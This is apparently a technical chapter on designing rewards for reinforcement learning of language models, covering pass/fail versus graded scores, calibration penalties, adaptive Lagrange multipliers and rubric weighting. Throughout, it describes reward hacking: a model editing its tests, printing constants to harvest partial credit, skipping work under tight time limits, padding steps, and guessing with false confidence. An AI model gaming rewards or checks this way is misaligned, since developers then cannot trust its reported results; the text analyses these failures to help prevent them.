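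Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, compared pass/fail and graded rewards for translation. They trained small models to solve maths problems in five languages other than English, partly by rewarding them for translating English problems accurately. To score a translation, the model tried to solve the translated problem six times, reasoning in English. The pass/fail reward was 1 if at least one attempt gave the right answer. The graded reward was 1 if the success rate was less than 0.2 below the rate on the original problem, 0.5 if the drop was larger, and 0 if all six attempts failed.

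The model trained with the pass/fail reward reached an average accuracy of 47.4%, against 46.8% with the graded one. Liu and colleagues suggest that six attempts are too few to measure a success rate, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, both in English and in a perfect translation. The graded reward requires the translation to get at most one fewer correct answer than the original. Counting only problems that the model solved at least twice in English, as the training did, a perfect translation would fail this requirement by chance about 22% of the time. It would fail the pass/fail test only 1.6% of the time.

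Even so, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is too small to be conclusive, because changing the length of the hints used elsewhere in the same training moved accuracy by up to 0.5 points. The test also changed only the reward for translations, not the reward for final answers.

Whether a score of 0 reflected a bad translation mattered more. If the model can't solve a problem in any language, even a perfect translation earns 0. Liu and colleagues therefore trained translation only on problems the model solved in English in at least two of six attempts. The rate of false negatives, correct translations that earned 0, fell from 31.3% to 5.2%. Requiring three successes lowered it to 3.8% but left fewer problems to train on, and final accuracy dropped from 47.4% to 45.3%.

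### Graded scores that rise without the goal

A graded score can also be precise and still measure the wrong thing. COMET, a widely used automatic score for translations, gave 0.872 to a translation that changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral" and 0.831 to the accurate one. The wrong version drops a condition needed to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues compared COMET's rankings with GPT-5's on 200 pairs of translations from general text and 200 from maths problems. The rankings matched on 59% of the general pairs but only 46% of the maths pairs.

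Factual accuracy has the same weakness if the score is the share of claims that a search confirms. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, scores 80%. Adding ten trivial but true claims raises the score to 90%, although both false claims remain. A pass/fail reward that gives 1 only to answers with no false claims would give both versions 0. But a model can earn that reward by saying very little, so the developer also needs a signal for usefulness.

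### Confident guessing

Pass/fail rewards for answers also encourage models to guess and to overstate their confidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average by guessing, and it loses nothing by presenting the guess as certain.

A developer can discourage guessing by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −w for a wrong answer. Guessing then gets a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the probability of being right is above w/(1+w). This threshold is 50% for w = 1 and 75% for w = 3.

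Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a calibration term instead. The model states its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q-c)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2.$$

The average penalty is smallest at q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which still rises with accuracy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.8 if it claims to be certain.

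The calibration term also makes groups of wrong answers useful for training. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one stated with 20% confidence earns −0.04, so the model learns to be less sure of answers it gets wrong. No wrong answer can outscore a right one, because right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0.

That safeguard depends on the penalty having an upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, even if it reported its confidence honestly, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

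### A rule for choosing

These cases suggest a rule based on the judge's noise, the pass rate, and whether the developer values quality beyond the cut.

A noisy judge and a pass/fail cut both weaken GRPO's push towards useful habits by lowering the reward's correlation with quality. By the earlier calculation for normally distributed scores, even a perfect pass/fail verdict has a correlation with quality of only 0.80 if half of all attempts pass, 0.66 if 16% pass and 0.36 if 2.3% pass. GRPO learns more about quality from a graded score than from any pass/fail verdict if the score's correlation with quality is above the figure for that pass rate. A graded score with a correlation of 0.6 is therefore better than even a perfect pass/fail verdict if only 2.3% of attempts pass, but could be worse than a good one if half pass.

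The developer can estimate an upper limit on a graded score's correlation with quality by having the judge score the same attempts twice. The limit is the square root of the correlation between the two sets of scores, so if that correlation is 0.36, the judge's correlation with quality is at most 0.6. This test detects random noise but not bias shared by both sets of scores. COMET would get a correlation of 1 even if its scores were biased, because it gives the same translation the same score every time.

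This comparison assumes that every improvement counts equally. If the developer cares only whether an attempt passes, a perfect pass/fail check has a correlation of 1 with the goal, while a perfect graded score has a correlation of at most 0.80. The check is then the better target, provided groups contain both passes and failures.

A graded score is appropriate when the measurement is accurate and further improvement has value. Yes/no questions are better when a judge can't reliably make fine distinctions, or when an attempt either meets the goal or doesn't. If passes are rare, the developer can keep the pass/fail check as a gate but needs another way to learn from failures.

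The rule fits the object-location experiment described earlier, where the overlap between boxes was measured exactly, tighter boxes were better, and the graded reward produced many more nearly perfect boxes. It also fits the image-question results if the judge was as noisy as Shu and colleagues believe. For translations, the rule favours pass/fail, which did slightly better, but the gap is too small to confirm the rule. None of these experiments is an independent test, because the rule was drawn up with knowledge of their results.

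### Partial credit below the gate

The simplest way to learn from failures is to give them a reward that is always lower than the reward for a pass. Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes all ten tests and otherwise earns half the fraction of tests it passes. The table leaves out F, which edited its tests. The last column shows the advantages in a group containing only the three failures.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage among A to E | Advantage among C, D and E |
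|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | +1.15 | |
| B | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | +1.15 | |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.45 | −0.20 | +1.27 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 0.20 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| E | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | −1.29 | −1.18 |

Training pushes the model slightly away from C when some programs pass every test, but towards C when none do, because C is then the best example available.

As with small weights, making the partial credit smaller doesn't weaken its effect in a group where every attempt fails, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. This also makes partial credit easy to exploit. If the correct answer is 0 in two of the ten tests, a program that always prints 0 gets a reward of 0.1. If the other seven programs in its group pass no tests, its advantage is +2.65.

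*R3S* (Liu et al.) gave partial credit in a way that avoids this problem. When the model reasoned in the target language, a right answer earned 1 if it had the correct format and language and didn't repeat itself. A wrong answer that met those conditions earned 0.1, and everything else earned 0. This part of the training used only groups with at least one right answer. Suppose one of six answers is right, four are wrong but well formed, and one is malformed. Their advantages are +2.22, −0.39 and −0.68 respectively. The model learns to prefer well-formed answers, but a wrong answer never scores highest in its group.

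HERO, a method from 2025, also ranks attempts within the passed and failed classes, using a learned score. The reward ranges for the two classes don't overlap, so a failed attempt can't earn more than a passing one, however high its learned score. For example, failures could earn between 0 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.

The learned score alone still determines the advantages when a whole group passes or a whole group fails, since nothing else varies. A developer can limit this by setting a minimum for the number that GRPO divides by. If C, D and E earn 0.1, 0.044 and 0, C's advantage is +1.27 with ordinary GRPO, but +0.17 if the divisor can't fall below 0.3. The model can then still learn from failures, but they influence it less than real successes.

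### Soft gates

A hard gate has a sudden jump at the cut. A soft gate instead lets the auxiliary signal count for more as the primary signal improves, as in the search agent's reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use this idea to keep answers short. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), changes a task reward R to

$$R \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

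where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in the group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward.

If R is always 0 or 1, this is a hard gate, like the brevity bonus that only correct answers could earn. A group of wrong answers still gives no training signal. The gate is soft only if R is graded, because length then matters a little for weak answers and more for good ones.

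Li and colleagues also tested a version for graded rewards in which the length penalty applied only above a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the final task reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the untrained model's. They attribute this to the sudden drop in reward at the threshold. With α = 0.33 and a threshold of 0.7, an average-length answer with a task reward of 0.69 keeps all of it, while one with 0.71 drops to 0.46, so the better answer receives a lower reward. In their chat experiments, however, α was only 0.00133. If this test used the same value, the drop was about 0.001 and could matter only among answers with nearly equal rewards.

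The table compares GR3 with GRPO without a length penalty. The first three rows are for a 7B reasoning model, and the last is for an 8B chat model.

| Test | GRPO score | GRPO tokens | GR3 score | GR3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1 | 11,079 | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 44.7 | 12,540 | 46.9 | 8,582 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.4 | 10,956 | 41.6 | 7,504 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 90.6 | 2,343 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

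The maths results are weak evidence about soft gates, because maths answers are either right or wrong and GR3 acts as a hard gate on them. The chat result is more relevant because its task reward was a graded score from a reward model. GR3 kept that score high and kept answers at about the same length as before training, when they averaged 1,171 tokens.

GR3 needed two further precautions. Li and colleagues removed groups in which every answer got the highest task reward, because only length varies within them. They also chose the largest α for which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never received a negative advantage. This doesn't protect every right answer, because when nearly all answers in a group are right, the longest ones score below the group's average however small α is.

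A soft gate lets a good score on one signal partly make up for a bad score on another. With α = 0.33, an answer with a task reward of 0.6 and half the average length gets a final reward of 0.52, while one with a task reward of 0.7 and one and a half times the average length gets 0.47. The model can therefore raise its reward by giving a shorter, worse answer, so a soft gate is unsuitable for failures that no other score should offset.

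### Step scores when every attempt fails

Partial credit gives a failed attempt a single number, but the attempt may contain both good and bad steps. A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses one only when no attempt in a group gets the right answer. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO.

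Such groups are common on hard problems. After one pass through the training data with ordinary GRPO, a 1.5B model still had no correct attempt for 39.9% of the prompts in MATH and 78.2% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH.

When all attempts fail, VeriGate works as follows:

1. The process reward model scores every step of every attempt.
2. Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same attempt.
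3. The method subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.
4. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage.

Adding later scores gives an early step credit for leading to good work. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model. They also found that when training without the gate used the step scores as the reward for whole solutions, those scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

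VeriGate restricts this kind of reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the model could still learn to write more steps instead of better ones. Adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding steps to one attempt changes them. Suppose one failed solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has six steps that score 0.5 each. The first step of the short solution gets an advantage of +0.36, while the first step of the long one gets +1.71, despite its lower score, because more steps follow it.

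The step scores are also least reliable on hard problems, where VeriGate relies on them most. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions received low scores.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) gives separate credit to each part of an attempt without changing the pass/fail reward. The method trains a model to use tools such as a search engine. A second component, the critic, estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each part. The change in that estimate is the part's advantage.

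Suppose the estimate is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.6 after a search, and falls to 0.5 when the model summarises the results badly. The final answer is wrong and earns 0. The search gets +0.3, the summary −0.1 and the answer −0.5, for a total of −0.3. An ordinary pass/fail reward would have discouraged the useful search along with the other steps.

On three search benchmarks, this method gave the right answer more often than the best competing reinforcement-learning method, by 6.7 percentage points with a 7B model and 9.6 points with a 3B model. The method relies on an accurate critic, and the 7B model did about 9 points worse on one benchmark when the critic had no preliminary training. Since the final reward still depends on whether the answer exactly matches the reference, a flawed critic can give credit to the wrong part of an attempt but can't make a wrong answer count as right.

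Detailed feedback can also take more compute than its benefit justifies. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each point. The share of correct endings showed whether a segment had improved the chance of success. After the same number of updates, a 1.5B model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the additional endings made up 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods used the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the detailed method, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

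This compares credit for steps with credit for whole answers, so it doesn't show whether graded answer scores are better than pass/fail ones. It also doesn't rule out VeriGate, which uses a separate network to score steps, and only in failed groups. A fair test of VeriGate would give ordinary GRPO extra training time equal to the time VeriGate spends scoring steps.

### Sampling again

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and trains only on groups that contain both passes and failures. DAPO, a training method from 2025, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and samples more prompts to replace them. Every group used in an update then provides a training signal, but the discarded attempts still take time to generate. At a pass rate of 5%, a developer has to generate about three groups of eight attempts to get one with mixed results. When Singh and colleagues counted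 the discarded tokens in tests on small Qwen3 models, DAPO's resampling ended 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO.

Resampling can concentrate training on the checker's mistakes, even though it adds no new score for the model to exploit. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. About 8% of groups of eight answers will contain an accepted one. Resampling keeps those groups and discards the rest, so every accepted answer it keeps for that problem is wrong.

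Predicting which prompts will be useful before generating any answers saves compute. Singh and colleagues estimated the model's chance of success on 24 prompts at a time, then trained on the six closest to 50% and two others chosen at random. At equal token budgets, this raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points and another's by 0.8, but four other models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

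Prompt selection increased the share of groups with a signal by 8 to 19 points in every setting tested at the standard learning rate, but accuracy didn't improve in all of them, so avoiding no-signal groups isn't enough to guarantee better learning. Selection helped mostly when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate prompts, in which case it moved training towards easier problems. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the selection method.

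A developer can instead make the same problem easier. Liu and colleagues did this in *R3S* when all six attempts in the target language failed. They gave the model the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English solutions, then sampled six more attempts. At least one new attempt succeeded in 70–80% of these cases, and they trained on those new groups. They discarded the new groups in which every attempt failed.

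Adding hints during training raised a 1.7B model's accuracy from 44.1% to 46.5% on tests without hints, so the model had learned something it could use without them. Adding hints also leaves the standard for a correct answer unchanged. The main risk is that the model learns to complete a good beginning without learning to find one, so testing without hints is essential.

### Raising the threshold as the model improves

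A fixed threshold can be too hard early in training and too easy later. In the earlier example, almost all programs met the 100 ms limit once their average running time had fallen to 60 ms. Lowering the limit to 60 ms makes half of them fail, so most groups provide a signal again.

The new limit should depend on the model's recent results for the same task, because 60 ms may be slow for one problem and impossible for another. It shouldn't loosen when performance drops, or the model could make the test easier by getting worse. It should stop tightening once further improvement wouldn't help users or would fall within measurement noise.

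Stricter time limits give the model more incentive to cheat. Without a correctness gate, a limit that no program can meet while doing the full work trains the model to skip the work, as happened with the plain sum and a limit of 3 ms. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the fastest programs by hand before each new limit takes effect.

A moving threshold also makes the training reward harder to interpret. If the limit always follows the model's median running time, about half of all programs pass throughout training, no matter how much faster they get. The developer needs a fixed set of tasks and a fixed limit to see whether the model is improving.

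## Limits enforced by penalties that adjust during training

A developer can fix a limit and let the penalty for breaking it change during training, instead of moving the threshold. The model maximises one signal, and the training software raises the penalty on another until its average is within the developer's limit.

### The multiplier update

Let $r$ be a rollout's main reward and $c$ its cost. The cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, or a graded amount such as running time. With a limit $d$, the problem is

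$$\text{maximise the average of } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average of } c \le d.$$

The software turns this into a single reward,

$$r - \lambda\,(c - d),$$

where $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that is never negative. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every rollout, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. What remains is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each violation. After each batch, the software compares the measured average cost $\hat{c}$ with the limit and changes the multiplier:

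$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{c} - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests language models on clinical tasks, uses this rule. With a limit of 1%, a step size of 10 and a multiplier that starts at zero, four updates might look like this.

| Update | Measured violation rate | Change in the multiplier | Multiplier afterwards |
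|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 × 0.02 = +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2% | 10 × 0.01 = +0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 10 × (−0.005) = −0.05 | 0.25 |

When the model just meets the limit, the multiplier stays at 0.30, because without a penalty the violations would probably return. The multiplier falls only when the violation rate is below the limit. After five more updates at a violation rate of 0.5%, it would reach zero, and training would continue on the main reward alone.

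### A limit in place of an exchange rate

When a multiplier replaces a fixed weight, the developer sets a tolerable violation rate instead of deciding how much reward to subtract for a violation, and training determines the size of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

A fixed weight may be unable to produce the desired violation rate. For example, a model might have a careful behaviour that earns 0.8 and never breaks the rule, and a risky one that earns 0.9 but breaks it 20% of the time. With a penalty of 0.49 per violation, the risky behaviour has the higher average reward, so the model ends up with 20% violations. With a penalty of 0.51, the careful behaviour has the higher average, so the model ends up with no violations. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two averages 0.8 after penalties,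 so the reward does not steer the model towards the mixture that exactly meets a 1% limit, which is 5% risky and 95% careful.

An adjustable multiplier fluctuates around 0.5 and can hold the violation rate near 1% over time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that training may not reach the solution with a fixed multiplier, even an ideal one. They also note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the averages over training, not for the final model. A developer therefore has to measure the violation rate of the version they plan to release.

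### What an average permits

A gate gives every detected violation the floor reward, whereas a limit of 1% allows 10,000 violations in a million answers, and the multiplier can fall to zero while they continue. The violations can also be concentrated on a few prompts: a model that breaks the rule 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts, and never on the rest, still meets the limit.

Setting a separate limit for each kind of prompt prevents compliance on one kind from offsetting violations on another. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate penalty multiplier for each spending budget an agent may face, so careful spending under a generous budget can't make up for overspending under a tight one.

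Graded costs allow another kind of compensation, in which very harmless answers offset a very harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model that scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. They wanted every answer to score zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Nine answers at −1 can then offset one at +9, because the average is zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and response, which rules this out.

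The same thing happens with running times. The six programs average 116 ms, but without E, the empty program, the average is 138 ms. Under a limit on average running time, every program that exits immediately allows another to run longer without breaking the limit. A developer can avoid this by averaging only over correct programs.

### Overshoot and delay

Suppose the model in the earlier example starts out taking only the risky way. The first update raises the multiplier by 10 × 0.19 = 1.9, almost four times the value of 0.5 at which the two behaviours earn the same. Even if the violations then stop, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per update and needs 14 updates to get back to 0.5. In the meantime the penalty is too high and the model becomes too cautious. Once the penalty is too low, violations return and the cycle can repeat. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot, but the model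 then breaks the limit for longer.

This happens because the multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed making the penalty also depend on the current error and on how fast it is changing, a remedy that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. In the four updates above, adding ten times the current excess to the multiplier would give penalties of 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, so the penalty would start higher and come down sooner.

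Other software details can also delay the multipliers' response. Moskovitz and colleagues used an S-shaped function to keep their multipliers within bounds, and found that momentum in the updates left them high for too long after the model had met its limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) replaced the S-shaped function with simple clipping because the function made the multiplier change more slowly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, measures cost with a moving average, which smooths out noise but includes the costs of answers from older versions of the model.

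When violations are rare, a single batch gives an unreliable estimate of how often they occur. Suppose the limit is 1% and 3% of rollouts break the rule. With 64 rollouts per update, 14% of batches contain no violation, and the multiplier falls after those batches even though the true rate is three times the limit. If the limit were one in 100,000, a model at the limit would produce a violation in about one in 196 batches of 512.

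### Limits the model cannot meet

If the model can't get its violation rate below 3%, a limit of 1% makes the penalty multiplier rise by at least 0.2 at every update. After 100 updates the multiplier is at least 20, and training puts far more weight on avoiding violations than on the task. A faulty detector can have the same effect. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the measured rate stays near 5% however well the model behaves, unless the model learns to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

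A cap on the multiplier stops it from growing further, but the penalty weight is then fixed and the model may still violate the limit. Checking whether the limit is attainable before the main training run is therefore still useful, for example by training the model only to meet the limit and measuring how often it does.

### Early work on reward models

Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and the cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Each round used new data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier doesn't account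 for the whole improvement.

A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

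Moskovitz and colleagues used limits to stop a model from exploiting its reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using one score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. As either score rose during training, an independent evaluation first improved and then got worse. They called the turning point a *proxy point* because beyond it the score is no longer a good proxy for quality. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found for each score separately.

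The most successful method tested trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing both scores to their proxy points. The multipliers could become negative, which pushed a score back down if it rose past its proxy point. This method beat a weighted sum with tuned weights, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

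The evaluation averaged other automatic text measures and did not use human judgement, and finding the proxy points took several training runs. A later version searched for them during a single run. With either version, the developer needs a measurement more trustworthy than the reward models.

### Adding a multiplier to GRPO

A multiplier, like any other weight, may not have its intended influence if the software adds the penalty to the reward before GRPO normalises the total. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that changing one multiplier in this setup also changes the influence of the main reward and every other limit. They instead normalise each signal, as GDPO does, and then apply the multipliers.

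This matters most when violations are rare. In the earlier example, a habit gains 0.1 per attempt and adds one violation per thousand attempts. If GRPO normalises the total, neither a fixed penalty nor a rising multiplier can stop that habit. With separate normalisation, the penalty outweighs the habit's gain once the multiplier reaches about 660. But Girgis and colleagues make all the weights add up to 1, so the main reward would keep a weight of only 0.0015 and the model would learn almost nothing about its task.

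*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the multiplier remains the amount of reward subtracted per unit of the constrained quantity.

Girgis and colleagues compared limits, gates and fixed weights on a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter model planned a car's path from camera images. The limits allowed each of three failures in up to 1% of scenes: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and breaking the rules on driving direction. The overall score for a scene is a product, so any of these failures makes it zero.

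| Training | Overall score, real scenes | Stayed in the drivable area, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.444 |
| Overall score as the reward (hard gate) | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.381 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.385 |
| Limits, added then normalised | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.436 |
| Limits, normalised then added | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.516 |

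The gate made the model worse even by the score it was trained on. The model initially left the drivable area in about a fifth of the scenes, so the gate gave many attempts the same reward of zero, regardless of how they differed. The limits worked much better, but the best version stayed in the drivable area in only 92.8% of real test scenes, well short of 99%.

The same gap appeared on school maths problems. Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and required a minimum rate of correct answers, which guards against the guessing that persisted under the Lagrangian penalty in the earlier brevity experiment. The minimum was 75% for a 1.5B model, 90% for a 3B model and 95% for a 7B model. All three met it in training, but on test problems they reached 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7%. Girgis and colleagues call the shift small, though the 3B model fell almost ten points below its minimum.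 A developer who needs a given rate in use should set a higher minimum in training and check the rate on new problems.

The 7B model was correct more often than one trained with GDPO, which reached 76.8%. Its answers were also twice as long (257 tokens, against 127 for the GDPO model), so some of the gain may come from a different balance between length and correctness.

### Token budgets

Length is convenient to limit because every answer has one. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5B reasoning model an average budget of 2,000 tokens. Their first version counted every token towards the cost, which drove the model towards extremely short answers whenever the multiplier was above zero. They then set the cost of an answer of length $L$ to zero up to the budget $B$ and to $(L-B)/B$ beyond it.

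The multiplier also has a ceiling of $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1. While the multiplier is below this ceiling, a correct answer always earns more than zero, so a short wrong answer can't outscore a correct one.

Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell only from 51.06% to 50.28%, while answer length fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens. The model used 3,976 tokens on AIME problems and 1,556 on the easier MATH collection. Limiting the average length was useful here because hard problems need longer answers. A strict limit of 2,000 tokens per answer would have prevented most of the extra length on AIME.

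Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, tested whether the adjustment itself helps. They trained the same models with a constant penalty and with one that started at the same value and then adapted. The table shows averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Model and target length | Constant penalty | Adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 31.5% correct, 6,635 tokens | 33.9% correct, 5,873 tokens |
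| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 73.5% correct, 15,953 tokens | 74.6% correct, 14,428 tokens |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 69.9% correct, 12,072 tokens | 70.1% correct, 12,042 tokens |

The adjustable penalty did better than the constant one in the first two cases and about equally well in the third. The comparison used only one constant value per setting, so a better-tuned constant might have closed the gap. The test answers were longer than the targets in every case.

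The multiplier has its own settings to tune, including its starting value, step size and ceiling. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids these settings by switching between two goals. It trains the model to shorten its reasoning while accuracy is high enough, and to restore accuracy when it falls below a reference model's.

### When to use an adjustable penalty

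This method suits an undesirable property that occurs often enough to measure in every batch, has a known tolerable level, and never does unacceptable harm in a single case. Average answer length meets all three conditions. So does the share of correct programs that take longer than 100 ms, if users can accept a few slow ones.

The developer still needs a gate to rule out editing the test files, and can combine it with a limit on running time. If the developer has no particular running time in mind but knows how many milliseconds a readability point is worth, a fixed weight expresses that trade-off more directly.

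## Combining many rubric criteria into one score

No test suite can check medical advice or an essay, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. A judge model then decides which criteria each answer meets. Each criterion is a separate signal, so a single answer may produce a dozen signals.

### A high score for a dangerous answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the criteria with a normalised weighted sum:

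$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weights come from labels: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". A pitfall criterion describes a mistake, and an answer meets the criterion by avoiding it.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old with a fever, and the model writes three answers. The first is detailed but recommends a dangerous dose. The second is short and safe, and the third gives no dose.

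| Criterion | Weight | Detailed, dangerous | Short, safe | No dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose and how often to repeat it | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains that the dose depends on weight | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Suggests fluids and rest | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |
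| Does not recommend a dangerous dose | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The dangerous answer gets the highest reward even though the one criterion it fails is the most important. Its GRPO advantage is +1.25, compared with −0.05 for the short answer and −1.20 for the answer without a dose.

A larger weight on the last criterion can change the order. Above 1.7, the short safe answer scores higher than the dangerous one, and above 2.4 so does the answer without a dose. Only a weight above 3.4, the total of all the other weights, puts the dangerous answer below every safe one. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge model set weights by a similar rule. Breaking an "avoid" criterion should lose an answer at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more of the criteria that the "avoid" criterion guards. Rubrics contain few "avoid" criteria because an author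 can list what a good answer should include but not every way it can go wrong, so these criteria need the extra weight.

A gate has the same effect without a calculation. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for the positive criteria but removes all of it if the judge confirms a pitfall. If the developer multiplies the reward by zero for a response with a dangerous dose, the three advantages become −1.37, +1.00 and +0.36.

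### Overlapping criteria and arbitrary weights

One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Two of the seven criteria reward the calculation, and three concern giving only part of the calculated amount. When the criteria are weighted by their labels, the calculation accounts for 32% of the total and the partial dose for 49%. These shares depend on how many times the model that wrote the rubric restated each idea, not on anyone's decision about how much each idea should count.

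The developer can merge duplicate criteria before training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each write a checklist for the same question, and a later step keeps the items that most checklists include and removes redundant ones. This catches repeated wording but misses different criteria that the same answers nearly always meet, which also act as one criterion with their combined weight.

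The numbers behind the labels are also arbitrary. In the bicarbonate rubric, the model that wrote the criteria gave the essential ones a weight of 5 and the pitfall a weight of −1, so the pitfall counts one-fifth as much as an essential criterion. With the label weights used in training, it counts nine-tenths as much.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different versions of the rubrics. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because a model can't easily guess which mistakes another model will make. An average score is also a poor test of pitfalls, since it would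 barely change if a few more answers in a thousand recommended a dangerous dose.

### Criteria that no longer separate the answers

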